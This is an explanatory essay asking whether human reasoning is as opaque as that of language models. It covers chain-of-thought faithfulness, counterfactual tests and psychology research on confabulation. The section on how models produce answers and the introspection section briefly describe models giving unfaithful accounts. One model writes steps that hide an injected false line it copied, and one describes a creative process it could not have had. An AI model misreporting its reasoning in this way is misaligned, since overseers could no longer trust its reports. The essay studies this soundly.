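# Human and language model reasoning compared: do people have transparent, checkable reasoning?

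## What does it mean to say that human reasoning is opaque too?

A large language model is a program that generates text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. People use these models for help with medical questions, hiring, legal work and mathematics, but nobody, including the engineers who build them, can fully explain how a model reaches a given answer. Critics therefore call the models opaque, or black boxes. This criticism usually assumes that people's reasoning can be examined. Legge (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, contrasts AI systems with human problem-solvers, whose reasoning "can be articulated and examined".

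A common reply rejects that assumption. People are opaque too, it goes, and the full argument has three steps:

1. People cannot observe how they reach their decisions, and the reasons they give are often wrong.
2. Society relies on people's decisions anyway, in courts, hospitals and personnel departments.
3. So the fact that nobody can see how a language model reaches its answers is no special objection to relying on it.

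Some defenders of AI argue that because human reasoning is opaque too, nobody should demand more transparency from a machine than from a person. Philosophers disagree about this double-standard argument.

Society clearly relies on people's decisions, and how little people know about how they make them is a question for psychology. The weak point in the argument is the inference that society can therefore rely on opaque models too. This follows only if people have nothing else to offer that a model lacks, such as reasons that others can test or a known record of being right.

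### Who makes the claim

Peter Norvig, then research director at Google, gave an early and clear version of the argument that human reasoning is opaque too in Sydney on 22 June 2017. According to Computerworld's *Google's research chief questions value of 'Explainable AI'*, Norvig said that asking people for their reasons does not reveal how they decided, because they decide first and, when asked, generate an explanation that "may not be the true explanation". He thought machine learning might end up working the same way, with one system producing answers and another explaining them. Axios' *The battle behind making machines more human-like* (2017) summarised the speech as an argument that future computers shouldn't have to explain themselves at all. Norvig's reported position was milder, that explanations are good to have but not enough on their own.

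Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, compared AI models to human brains on 30 May 2024, when Nicholas Thompson of *The Atlantic* asked him whether OpenAI's failure to understand its models was a reason to stop releasing more powerful ones. "We don't understand what's happening in your brain at a neuron-by-neuron level," Altman answered, and yet people can follow rules, and others can ask them to explain why they think something. The wording comes from a machine-made transcript, Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Sam Altman (remote) and Nick Thompson (in-person)* (2024), but a news report, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI doesn’t understand how AI works*, has nearly the same words. Altman also said that OpenAI had not solved the problem of understanding its models and that more understanding would be better. In an interview with Harvard Magazine (2024), he had doubted whether knowing what every artificial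 neuron does was the right goal.

Norvig and Altman lean toward similar conclusions, but Norvig discounts the reasons people give when asked, while Altman treats them as grounds for confidence. If Norvig is right, Altman's comparison is considerably weaker, because the explanations that are supposed to make up for not seeing the neurons may be false.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, calls the confabulations of language models "exactly what people do, we do it all the time". Gary Marcus, a critic of current AI, quotes this remark in *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton’s weakest argument*. The remark is about whether people and models make similar errors (Marcus replies that they do not). It bears only indirectly on whether human reasoning is opaque, though people often group it with claims that it is. Hinton was responding to the charge that models invent facts, and a chatbot can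 make up a reference without giving any account of how it reached an answer.

In *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest*, Šekrst (2026) describes people's accounts of themselves as partial and often confabulated, and finds the written reasoning of language models much the same. Šekrst still concludes that reasons are no use as an audit trail if they do not track the computation.

### How a language model produces its answer

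A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts all the text so far into numbers and uses many layers of arithmetic to compute a probability for every possible next token. Training on a vast body of text sets the constants in that arithmetic, called weights. The program picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the computation for each token in the answer.

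An engineer with access to the model can print out every number in this process, but we lack a translation from those billions of numbers into reasons a person could follow.

A chain of thought is the set of intermediate steps a language model writes before its final answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of finding the perimeter of a right triangle whose short sides are 5 cm and 12 cm. The model writes that it needs the third side, applies Pythagoras' theorem (25 + 144 = 169, so the side is 13 cm), adds 5, 12 and 13, and answers 30 cm. Researchers found in 2022 that such steps improve answers to logic and maths problems, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* Since 2024, companies have trained "reasoning models" to write these steps without being asked.

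Written steps can help a model reach an answer because once it has written "13 cm", that figure is part of the text from which it computes everything afterwards. But the steps need not describe what happens inside the layers. A model could in principle settle on an answer early and then write plausible steps leading to it. Experiments are needed to find out whether models do this, and the question is harder for outsiders to study because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish the raw chains of thought of their reasoning models.

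"The model's reasoning" can mean the computation the model performs or the text it writes, much as "her reasoning" can mean what went on in a person's head or what she said about it. The claim that people are opaque too is about the difference between their thinking and their account of it.

### Three properties and one job applicant

Suppose a manager rejects a job applicant and says the applicant has too little experience running a team. The advertised requirement was three years, and the CV shows one. An outsider might want to know whether this reason caused the rejection, whether it supports the rejection, and whether the rejection was right. The answer can be yes to one of these questions and no to another.

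| What happened | Did the stated reason cause the decision? | Does it support the decision? | Was the decision right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager saw the gap in the CV and stopped there. The applicant would have struggled in the job. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The applicant's accent put the manager off within a minute. The gap in the CV is real all the same, and the applicant would have struggled. | No | Yes | Yes |
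| The manager rejects the applicant over a spelling mistake and openly says so. The job involves no writing, but the applicant would have struggled for other reasons. | Yes | No | Yes |
| The manager acted on the gap in the CV. The applicant would have been the best team leader the firm ever had. | Yes | Yes | No |

The top row is the straightforward case, and each of the other rows differs from it in one answer. Someone can know that a reason is good without knowing whether it was the real one, and a sincere, sensible decision can still turn out badly.

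These questions correspond to three properties, which people who call human reasoning opaque tend to conflate. Process transparency means being able to find out how a conclusion was reached, in this case whether the manager was swayed by the CV or the accent. Checkability means being able to test whether the stated steps support the conclusion, however the manager reached it. Anyone with the CV and the advertisement can test "too little experience", which may fail the test, but no one can test "not the right fit". Reliability is how often the answers are right, which can't be judged from a single case. To measure it, an employer would need a long run of decisions and some idea of how the rejected applicants would have done, which employers seldom have.

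AI systems can also be reliable, or produce results that people can check, without process transparency. AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system, has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, and comparisons with data show that a high fraction of these predictions are very accurate. Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, thinks this record fairly justifies believing its next prediction, even though AI systems of this kind remain hard to understand. In May 2026, an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics. The company released only a rewritten summary of the model's chain of thought, but a mathematician can check a proof line by line without knowing how it was found.

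A good track record may not be enough. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI tells Quanta Magazine that it is more productive to talk about what the models can do than about how they do it. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, wants "the right answer for the right reason", and not just in fields where somebody can verify the result. Her worry seems sound for cases unlike those in the record. Suppose a manager has rejected applicants because of their accents, and all of them happened to be unsuitable. The manager will go wrong when a good applicant has the same accent, and nobody could predict that mistake from the past decisions alone.

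The argument from human opacity is weak here because its evidence concerns only process transparency. Even if psychologists showed that managers never know what moved them, we could still check a hiring decision against the CV and the advertisement, and examine the record of past hires. Whether language models do as well on those two counts is a separate question, and they might do better. Equal opacity would therefore not make people and models equally trustworthy.

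In Sydney, Norvig gave the example of a bank that refuses a loan and cites too little collateral. That may be the true reason, or the bank may have refused because of the applicant's skin colour, and we can't tell which from the explanation alone. Examining a large number of the bank's decisions can reveal a bias that no single refusal would, without relying on anyone's account of their own reasons. Norvig meant this to apply to both human and machine lenders.

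### Introspection, confabulation and faithfulness

On the everyday view, the manager knows by introspection that the reason was the CV and not the accent. Introspection means learning about one's own mental or internal states in a way that an outside observer cannot. Some philosophers doubt that this access is so special. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) explains their view that people work out their own minds in much the way they work out other people's, by interpreting behaviour. If so, a manager who reasons "I rejected her, her experience was thin, so that must have been why" is making an inference that any colleague could make.

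Comșa and Shanahan propose a looser test for language models. A self-report counts as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the report. One of their cases concerns temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses tokens. Google's Gemini correctly estimated that its temperature was low, citing the consistency of its recent responses. They count this as minimal introspection, but it doesn't meet the stricter definition because anyone reading the same responses could have made the same guess.

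Confabulation is giving a false account of one's own reasons or actions without intending to deceive. A manager who rejects a candidate because of an accent but blames the CV is confabulating, rather than lying, if she believes her own explanation. It is hard to establish whether a model intends to deceive, but easy to find cases where it gives a false account. Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The description included reading the poem aloud several times, which the model had no means of doing. They suggest that the model was imitating the many human accounts of writing in its training data.

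Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated account of reasoning matches the causes that produced the answer. Barez and colleagues ask that an account identify the causally important factors and correctly describe how they led to the decision, but they don't require it to list every internal computation. This somewhat weakens Altman's remark about neurons, because we can ask whether the accent caused the manager's decision without asking what every neuron in the manager's brain did.

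### Testing a stated reason

An explanation of a decision can sound sensible and still be false, so reading it closely won't establish that it is faithful. A better test is the counterfactual one of removing the cause it gives, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether the decision changes. The next step is to restore that cause and do the same with causes the explanation didn't mention.

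Suppose a manager says they rejected a job applicant for lack of experience. A researcher could test this by adding four years of management experience to the CV and submitting it again. If the manager still says no, lack of experience probably wasn't the deciding factor. The researcher could then restore the original CV and change the applicant's accent, name or age. If the answer changes, the manager's explanation left something out. This second test can catch a common kind of half-truth that the first would miss. If a manager rejects inexperienced applicants only when they have the wrong accent, adding experience would change the answer, so the explanation would pass the first test even though accent also mattered.

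Barez and colleagues describe the same kind of omission in their triangle problem. Someone adds the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" to the question. A model may then answer 32 cm and present the sum as its own working, without mentioning the line it copied. If the answer returned to 30 cm when the line was removed, that would show that the line had caused the error.

The method also works where nobody has given a reason. *Autonomní auto podivně zabrzdilo u kuželu*, an article on the Czech news site Centrum.cz, reports on a study in *Nature* by researchers from MIT and the company Motional, whose self-driving car kept stopping near a traffic cone. The car stopped in the same place again after the researchers removed the cone, which had looked like the obvious cause. A layer of human-readable concepts they had built into the system pointed instead to a stopped vehicle, though none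 was there.

Changing one factor at a time can make a true reason look false. Suppose an applicant has little experience and no certificate, and the manager would reject them for either one. Supplying the experience alone wouldn't change the decision, even though thin experience was a true reason for the rejection. Changing both factors together as well as separately avoids this problem.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that language models' output varies from run to run, and that irrelevant wording, even an added "Please answer this question", can affect how well they perform. A single changed answer therefore proves little. Suppose a model screens job applications and rejects an application in 80 runs out of 100. It rejects the same application 78 times when the CV lists more experience, and 35 times when only the name is changed. The added experience then hardly affects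 the decision, whatever reason the model writes, and the name affects it a good deal, at least if other trivial edits leave the figure near 80.

People are difficult to test for a different reason, because a manager who has already seen an applicant cannot judge her afresh with three more years of experience on her CV. Experimenters therefore randomly assign managers to see different versions of the same application. Comparing the managers' decisions shows what influences them as a group. It can also show that many of them are wrong about their reasons, but not which managers are wrong.

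## How often are people wrong about their own reasons?

Decades before Peter Norvig claimed that the explanation people give when asked may not be the true one, psychologists were testing the idea. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed earlier experiments, ran several small ones of their own, and concluded that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. In *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) counted 2,633 citations of that paper and complained that everyone returns to it but hardly anyone tries to improve on it.

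### The stockings

In the most famous of the small experiments, Nisbett and Wilson set up what looked like a consumer survey in a shop and asked passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but the 52 participants chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and almost everyone said no when asked directly whether it could have mattered. A second survey, with 378 people and four different nightgowns, also showed a preference for the right-hand end. The researchers discovered the effect by accident while testing whether the smell of the clothes made a difference.

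In their 2014 critical review, *Unconscious influences on decision making*, Newell and Shanks consider this a poor test, using an argument that goes back to a 1978 reply by Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller. Suppose a shopper works from left to right and prefers each new pair if it is no worse than the last. If the stockings are identical, she will always choose the pair on the far right. She really was comparing quality, so "the quality was better" is a fair report of how she chose, and she is right to deny that she cared about position, which only settled the order in which she looked. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one. Nobody would say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced that choice. To show that the shoppers lacked insight, Nisbett and Wilson would have had to ask whether they had compared the pairs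 one after another, and the shoppers would have had to deny it.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) similarly argues that the stocking experiment tests whether people know what caused a decision process, while introspection is supposed to give them knowledge of the process itself.

These objections clear the shoppers of making up their reasons, but an outsider still learns little from those reasons about what decided the choice. Suppose a manager interviews four equally good applicants, follows the same rule, hires the fourth and says that she was the strongest. This may be an accurate report of the comparison the manager made. But the order of the interviews decided who was hired, and the applicants couldn't learn that from the manager's explanation.

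### Pills, cords and detergent

Other experiments in the 1977 review are harder to explain away. In one from 1966, Nisbett and Stanley Schachter asked people to take a series of increasingly strong electric shocks. They first gave some people a dummy pill and said it would cause palpitations, trembling hands and butterflies in the stomach, which are also the usual effects of shocks. They expected these people to blame the pill for the feelings and find the shocks easier to bear. Those who had taken the pill did take four times as much current as people who had only the shocks to blame.

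An interviewer then told the pill-takers that they had taken more shock than average and asked why. One typical answer was that the person had built radios at 13 or 14 and had perhaps got used to electric shocks. Only 3 of the 12 people interviewed said they had thought the pill caused their symptoms. When the interviewer explained the theory, most found it interesting and thought it probably applied to other people, though not to them.

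Nisbett and Wilson admit that the researchers may have been wrong about what went on in these people's heads. But the groups clearly differed because of what the experimenters said about the pill. Building radios in childhood can't explain the difference unless the radio-builders all happened to land in one group.

In a 1931 experiment, Norman Maier hung two cords from the ceiling of a cluttered laboratory and asked people to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. There were several easy solutions, such as lengthening a cord with an extension lead, and after each one Maier asked for another. The hard solution was to tie a weight to one cord, set it swinging, and catch it while holding the other. Most people couldn't find it. Maier would then walk past and casually set a cord in motion, and they typically had the answer within 45 seconds.

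Maier immediately asked people how they had got the idea. One said, "It just dawned on me." A psychology professor described picturing monkeys swinging from trees across a river. After persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned the moving cord, which was the real hint. Even those reports are doubtful. Maier first gave some people another hint, twirling a weight on a cord, which he had found helped no one. All of them credited that hint and denied that the real one had played any part.

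Nisbett and Wilson concede that this is a single spatial puzzle, and that spatial thinking may be particularly hard to put into words. Also, only the people who credited the decoy gave a reason that Maier could show to be false. Those who said "It just dawned on me" were admitting that they didn't know, which is quite possibly true, and the professor may well have pictured the monkeys.

To study more ordinary cases, Nisbett and Wilson had 81 students memorise pairs of words, including "ocean–moon", and then name things such as a detergent. The word pairs doubled the share of students who gave the expected answers, such as Tide for the detergent, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, yet almost none gave them as a reason. They said Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

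These students may have been at least partly right about their reasons. If the share rose from 10% to 20%, about half of those who gave an expected answer would have given it anyway, and for them the mother's detergent could be the real explanation. For the rest, it may have been part of the explanation. Nisbett and Wilson accept that in several of their experiments the influence they planted may have been necessary for the answer but not sufficient, so people may have been right that something else mattered more.

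People also claimed influences that had no measurable effect. In one experiment, 90 students watched a documentary, some of them while a power saw ran in the corridor. Those who heard the saw rated the film no lower than anyone else, but 55% of them said the noise had lowered at least one rating. Students who saw the film out of focus did better, with only 27% blaming the picture for a low rating. This was the only case in the series where people were reasonably accurate. In another experiment, 152 students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother lets her baby drown. A graphic description of the baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to the emotional impact they reported, yet 86% of those who read it said it had added to the effect. Politeness could explain some of the answers about the film, because the experimenter apologised for the bad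 viewing conditions before asking about them, which made agreement the expected reply.

For *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) filmed two interviews with the same college instructor, who spoke English with a European accent. He was warm in one and cold in the other. Students who saw the warm version found his looks, mannerisms and accent appealing, and those who saw the cold version found them irritating. His face and accent were the same in both, so his manner must have changed how students judged them. The students who disliked him said the reverse, that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them dislike him. Politeness is a poor explanation for their answer. A manager who dislikes an applicant and then sincerely cites the applicant's "poor communication skills" could be making the same mistake.

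### Why outsiders guess the same causes

People explain their judgements fluently, even though they may not observe the causes. Nisbett and Wilson propose that they rely on shared ideas about what usually causes what. Suppose a friend says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. On this theory, his answer comes from considering why people generally enjoy parties, not from remembering what caused his own enjoyment. At most, he checked that the party wasn't full of people he disliked.

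Some of these ideas are explicit rules, as when a driver says she stopped because the light was changing. Others are common assumptions or lessons from experience, such as knowing that you're always grumpy after a bad round of golf. When people have none of these to draw on, they choose a cause that seems to resemble the effect. Maier's participants credited a weight twirling on a cord with giving them the pendulum idea because it seemed a more likely source than a cord that merely swayed. Similarly, knit and sheerness seem more like reasons to prefer a pair of stockings than its position on the table does.

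Under the theory, people can often be right about their reasons, because the true cause is sometimes both noticeable and what anyone would have guessed. But then a stranger who hears a description of the situation should be right just as often, and wrong in the same cases. The observer control uses this prediction to distinguish introspection from inference, by comparing people's reports about themselves with the guesses of outsiders who have the same evidence. A report counts as a sign of introspection only if it is more accurate than the outsiders' guesses.

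Nisbett and Nancy Bellows ran such a comparison with a job application. Women read a long file on an applicant for a job as a crisis-centre counsellor. The researchers varied whether the file said she was attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident. They also varied whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and said how much each of the five factors had influenced each rating. The outsiders, who never saw the file, answered questions such as how much knowing that someone was physically attractive would affect their liking for her.

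The results in the table are correlations, where 1 means two sets of figures rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

| What the readers judged | Readers' reports compared with the real effects | Readers' reports compared with outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy toward clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much they liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

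Readers knew very well what had shaped their judgement of the applicant's intelligence, and outsiders knew it equally well (0.98). The readers knew almost nothing about what had shaped their other three judgements, and the outsiders had the same wrong ideas.

This is the best evidence for the theory, but it has weaknesses. Each correlation compares five numbers with five others, one for each fact in the file, so the low ones are very rough. The numbers are also averages, which can hide accurate self-knowledge. If attractiveness made one reader like the applicant more and another like her less, and both said so correctly, their answers would cancel out along with the effects. For intelligence, the outsiders guessed so well that the readers had no room to do better, whether or not they were introspecting.

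When Smith and Miller reanalysed the data for their 1978 reply, they found clear evidence that the readers did have access to their own mental processes. They also complained that several of the studies used the wrong statistical tests, and that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the processes people supposedly can't access. They thought psychologists should find out when people have access instead of asking whether they do.

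Newell and Shanks add that in later experiments people predicted their own responses better than observers could, so the claim that outsiders do equally well is far too strong as a general rule. Nisbett and Wilson had allowed for some exceptions. For example, a man who knows he hates being slapped on the back by strangers can explain his irritation better than an onlooker can. But they attributed this advantage to his knowledge of his own history, and they expected such cases to be rare. That kind of knowledge proved so hard to separate from introspection that the research gradually stopped. Johansson and colleagues quote the psychologist Peter White, who concluded in 1987 that the original proposal was "at present untestable".

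### Swapped photographs

All these experiments compare groups. Researchers at Lund University in Sweden used a card trick to catch individuals giving false reasons. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), they showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. On some trials, the experimenter then slid the chosen photograph across the table, and the participant picked it up and explained the choice.

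Each participant saw 15 pairs of faces, and in three of them the experimenter had hidden a copy of the other face behind each photograph. After the participant chose one, he laid the pictures down and slid the hidden card across, covering the original with his sleeve. The participant then held the face she had rejected and had to say why she preferred it. People usually failed to notice the swap and often gave reasons for the option they had not chosen, which the researchers call choice blindness.

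There were 354 swaps, excluding those shown to two participants who saw through a clumsy performance of the trick. People noticed 46 of them (13%) at the time. Adding the swaps they identified in an interview afterwards, even if they also pointed to photographs that nobody had swapped, raises the total to 26% at most, so between 74% and 87% of the swaps went unnoticed. It made no difference whether the two faces were fairly similar or clearly different. People who could take as long as they liked to choose did somewhat better, but when the faces were clearly different, even they noticed no more than 27% of the swaps at the time.

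At the end, the researchers described such an experiment to the participants who had noticed nothing and asked whether they would have spotted a swap, and 84% said yes.

These figures are shares of swaps, and the share of people who are fooled every time is smaller. In an earlier version on a computer screen, with five swaps, participants caught 32% of the swaps, but only 9 of the 22 participants missed all five. People who catch one swap start looking out for others, and excluding the trials after each participant's first catch lowers the detection rate to 20%. The lower rate is closer to how people behave when they have no reason to be suspicious, which is how most of us make most of our choices.

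The reasons people gave for swapped faces resembled those they gave for faces they had chosen. Independent raters, who didn't know which were which, found no difference in how emotional, detailed or certain the reasons were. In their 2006 study, Johansson and colleagues repeated the experiment with 80 people, who caught 27.5% of the swaps. The researchers analyzed the transcripts using word counts and a statistical method for comparing the meaning of texts, and again found very few differences. One participant said she had picked a face, which she had in fact turned down, because "I like big eyes" and the woman had a nice mouth. Another said the face reminded them of a good friend.

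Some of these reasons cannot be true. If a man picks a blonde woman, is handed a photograph of a dark-haired one instead, and says he chose her for her dark hair, he is confabulating. The swap can therefore reveal confabulation in a single answer, whereas the older experiments relied on group averages.

It's less clear what follows for ordinary choices, where nobody swaps anything. Johansson and colleagues raise the radical possibility that people normally confabulate, and that the claim that they report their reasons truthfully is the one that needs support. They suspect this because participants gave similar reasons for swapped and unswapped faces. But true and false statements can sound alike. The similarity does show that a listener can't tell whether a reason is genuine from how it sounds. The participants were also answering a question with a false premise. Someone who trusts the experimenter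 and believes she chose this face will naturally look at it and say what is nice about it. Her false reason follows from her mistake about which face she picked.

There are also signs that their original choice still influenced some people without their realising it. Some explanations fitted only the face they had originally chosen, as when somebody praised a smile while holding a picture of a solemn woman. In about 5% of the reports on swapped faces, people who hadn't reported a swap began to question their own motives, significantly more often than for ordinary choices. The researchers also accept that a direct question after every choice would probably have led people to report more swaps, and that most people would have noticed them immediately if they had been asked to look for them.

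Later work suggests that people may keep better track of what they did than of what they wanted. In *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024), participants made the opposite error. They rejected the outcome they had wanted, with very high confidence, because they had reached it through the wrong action.

The Lund group next tested whether people could lose track of their moral and political opinions, which matter more to them than a quick preference between two strangers' faces. Volunteers filled in a questionnaire on a clipboard, and a concealed slip of paper reversed the meaning of some of the statements they had just marked. When the experimenter asked them to explain their answers, many didn't notice the change and argued for the opposite of the view they had expressed a few minutes earlier. In a related experiment before a Swedish election, the researchers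 altered people's answers on party policies, and people missed most of the changes. These results make it hard to dismiss choice blindness as specific to faces. Still, defending a reversed answer doesn't prove that a person had no real reasons for the original one, since she may see some merit on both sides and assume that she misread the question the first time.

### Patients with a divided brain

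Split-brain patients are a much more dramatic example. To treat severe epilepsy, surgeons have sometimes cut the main bundle of nerve fibres that connects the two halves of the brain. Afterwards, each half sees only one side of the visual field, and usually only the left half can speak.

The neuroscientists Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken claw to the left, speaking half of one such patient's brain and a snowy scene to the right half. They then asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand, which the left half controls, picked a chicken, and his left hand picked a shovel, which went with the snow. When they asked him why, he said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

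He answered without hesitation, and he wasn't lying. But the half of his brain that answered had never received the picture of the snow, so it couldn't have given the right reason even with perfect insight into its own workings. The case shows that a brain can produce a fluent but false explanation when the true cause is inaccessible. In people without this operation, the two halves exchange information all the time, so the case doesn't show how often healthy people lack access to the true cause.

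Johansson and colleagues also object to arguing from clinical cases. Patients' stories are often obviously false, and doctors recognise confabulation by its contrast with what healthy people say. If healthy people confabulate too, they do it plausibly, so that contrast is missing. The researchers swapped photographs to try to find a replacement for it.

### Certain that it is wrong, unable to say why

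The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues asked people to judge a story in which a brother and sister decide to sleep together once. The siblings use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people said it was wrong. When they mentioned the risk of birth defects, the interviewer reminded them of the contraception. Some said it would harm the siblings emotionally, and the interviewer pointed out that it hadn't. Eventually, some people said they couldn't explain why it was wrong but just knew it was. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding, and took it to mean that people first judge by intuition and come up with reasons afterwards.

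Edward Royzman and his colleagues replied that the participants may not have believed the story. Participants were told that nobody came to harm, but a sensible reader may doubt that two siblings could know this in advance, or that no harm would follow later. For such a reader, the risk of harm is still a good reason to condemn the siblings, and the interviewer doesn't refute it by repeating that nobody was harmed. When Royzman's group checked what participants believed, and also counted the view that incest is wrong in itself as a reason, they found that very few participants condemned the siblings without any grounds.

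This reply considerably weakens dumbfounding as evidence that moral reasons are an afterthought. Dumbfounding also differs from the other findings, because a person who says "I don't know why" has not given a false reason. The shoppers and the man with the radios did give false reasons, and it would have been more accurate for them to say they didn't know.

### Why there is no everyday rate

We can't tell from these figures how often a manager is wrong about why she rejected an applicant. Nisbett and Wilson say they chose situations in which they expected people to make mistakes. They add that they were bad at this, because most of the influences they expected to matter had no effect, and many they expected to have no effect did matter. Their own predictions were no more accurate than the participants' reports. This is a decent answer to the charge that they picked cases that suited them,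 but it doesn't make the cases typical. Shoppers seldom choose between identical stockings, and people who choose a photograph are seldom handed a different one.

To measure how often people are wrong about their own reasons in everyday life, a researcher would need a fair sample of the decisions people explain to each other, and would have to establish the true cause of each one without relying on the explanation. That is seldom possible after the decision.

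Newell and Shanks doubt that hidden influence is common. They say a test of awareness should be reliable, ask about the information that drove the decision, come during the decision or immediately afterwards, and make remembering as easy as possible. Many well-known experiments fail at least one of these requirements, and Newell and Shanks find little convincing evidence of unconscious influence in the areas of decision-making they review. Sher and Winkielman (2014) agree that such evidence is only as good as the measure of awareness, but think Newell and Shanks understate how much evidence there is.

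A single error rate might not mean much. Within a few minutes, the women who read the counsellor's file were almost perfectly accurate about the reasons for one of their judgements and very inaccurate about the reasons for the other three. Nisbett and Wilson expect people to be right when a cause is obvious and plausible, such as when they dislike a stranger because he hit them. They expect people to miss the influence of the order in which they saw things, a friendly gesture that somebody didn't make, and a speaker's posture or tone of voice.

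A hiring manager can probably be trusted when she says she turned someone down for lacking a driving licence the job requires. She is much less likely to know that the applicant's voice influenced her, or the brilliant candidate she had seen just before. Sam Altman has remarked that we can always ask people to explain their thinking, but asking helps least in cases of hidden bias, where an applicant would most want an answer.

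## When can people report their reasoning accurately?

Smith and Miller (1978) asked when people have access to their own thinking. Ericsson and Simon (1980) answered in *Verbal Reports as Data* that people can report what they are attending to while they are attending to it. They have to infer anything else they are asked about, and may get it wrong.

### What a person can put into words

Ericsson and Simon start from short-term memory, which holds the few things a person is attending to, perhaps four at a time. New items push out old ones. Some items reach long-term memory first, but storing a new one there takes eight to ten seconds, so people soon forget much of what passes through their minds.

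Suppose a woman multiplies 17 by 45 in her head. She works out that 7 times 45 is 315, adds 450 and gets 765. The 315, and the 3 she carried to get it, pass through her short-term memory, so she can say them aloud as she works. But she can't say how she knew that 7 times 5 is 35. She retrieved that product from long-term memory in a single step, so there were no intermediate stages to report. She also can't say how she recognises a friend, because the features that distinguish his face from others never enter her short-term memory.

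Practice reduces what people can report. Ericsson and Simon compare a well-practised skill to a compiled computer program, which runs much faster but no longer shows its intermediate results. An expert may therefore have less to report than a beginner. For example, a manager who has read ten thousand CVs and can reject one at a glance may know less about how she made her decision than a trainee who reads the CV line by line knows about his.

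A think-aloud report is what a person says while doing a task. Ericsson and Simon predict that talking will not change the person's thinking if the thoughts are already in words, and will only slow it down if the thoughts are images that are easy to describe. Their evidence includes a 1973 experiment in which people had to discover which feature, such as size or colour, distinguished pairs of letters. Those who thought aloud took about 50% longer than the silent group but solved as many problems.

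Asking people why they are doing something is different, because they don't normally have reasons in mind for each step and must come up with them. In 1962, Gagné and Smith gave people the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another. People who had to state a reason for every move found shorter solutions, and later did better on a harder version. Having to give reasons made them think harder, so what they said was a poor guide to how people solve the puzzle when nobody asks for reasons.

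A retrospective report is an explanation given after the choice or answer. If the task was short and the question comes immediately, some of the thinking may still be in short-term memory. If the question comes at the end of a long session and is as general as "How did you do these tasks?", people may generalise from the one problem they remember, redo a problem and describe that, or say how one ought to do such problems. Ericsson and Simon add that a "yes" to "Did you use X as a subgoal?" is weak evidence that someone did, since people can agree without remembering anything. It is much better evidence if they bring up X themselves.

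This account explains Nisbett and Wilson's results. The woman choosing stockings had probably never paid attention to their position on the table, so when someone asked about it, she had no memory of it and could only infer an answer. A think-aloud report would have left out the position too.

### Four tasks, with and without talking

Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, thought that researchers should check these claims by experiment and not rely on a theory to tell them which reports are safe. They had 24 students do four kinds of problem:

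- adding three three-digit numbers in their heads
- solving anagrams, such as turning GORRI into "rigor"
- choosing the gamble with the higher average payout, for example a 32% chance of $6.90 (worth $2.21) or a 54% chance of $4.30 (worth $2.32)
- completing Raven's matrices, a test in which one picks the missing figure in a pattern

Each student did one task in silence, one while thinking aloud, and two with a retrospective report after every problem. The researchers rotated which tasks went with which conditions so that they could compare all the conditions on each task.

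| Task | Change in correct answers when thinking aloud | Change in time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | down 14 percentage points | up 7% |
| Anagrams | no reliable change | up 44% |
| Gambles | up 20 percentage points | up 22% |
| Raven's matrices | no reliable change | up 7% |

Only the increases in time for anagrams and gambles were statistically reliable.

Ericsson and Simon's theory had led the researchers to expect different results. The gambles involve numbers that people can easily say aloud, so talking should not have changed the answers. Raven's matrices are pictures, so talking was more likely to interfere with them, but it did no harm. The theory did allow for trouble with addition, because holding several digits in mind leaves little room for anything else. Russo and colleagues speculate that students took more care over the gambles when somebody was listening to their mistakes.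 Only six students did each task in each condition, so the exact figures deserve less weight than the finding that talking helped with the gambles and hurt addition.

Students gave the retrospective reports within moments of each answer but still left out a lot. Those who had only their own answer in front of them when they reported made an average of 4.6 statements per Raven's matrices problem, compared with 17.7 in the think-aloud reports. For addition, the average fell from 10.1 to 7.6. On the two arithmetic tasks, students mostly left out the early steps. In addition problems, their reports of the first inferences fell by 82%, and their reports of the last ones fell by 30%.

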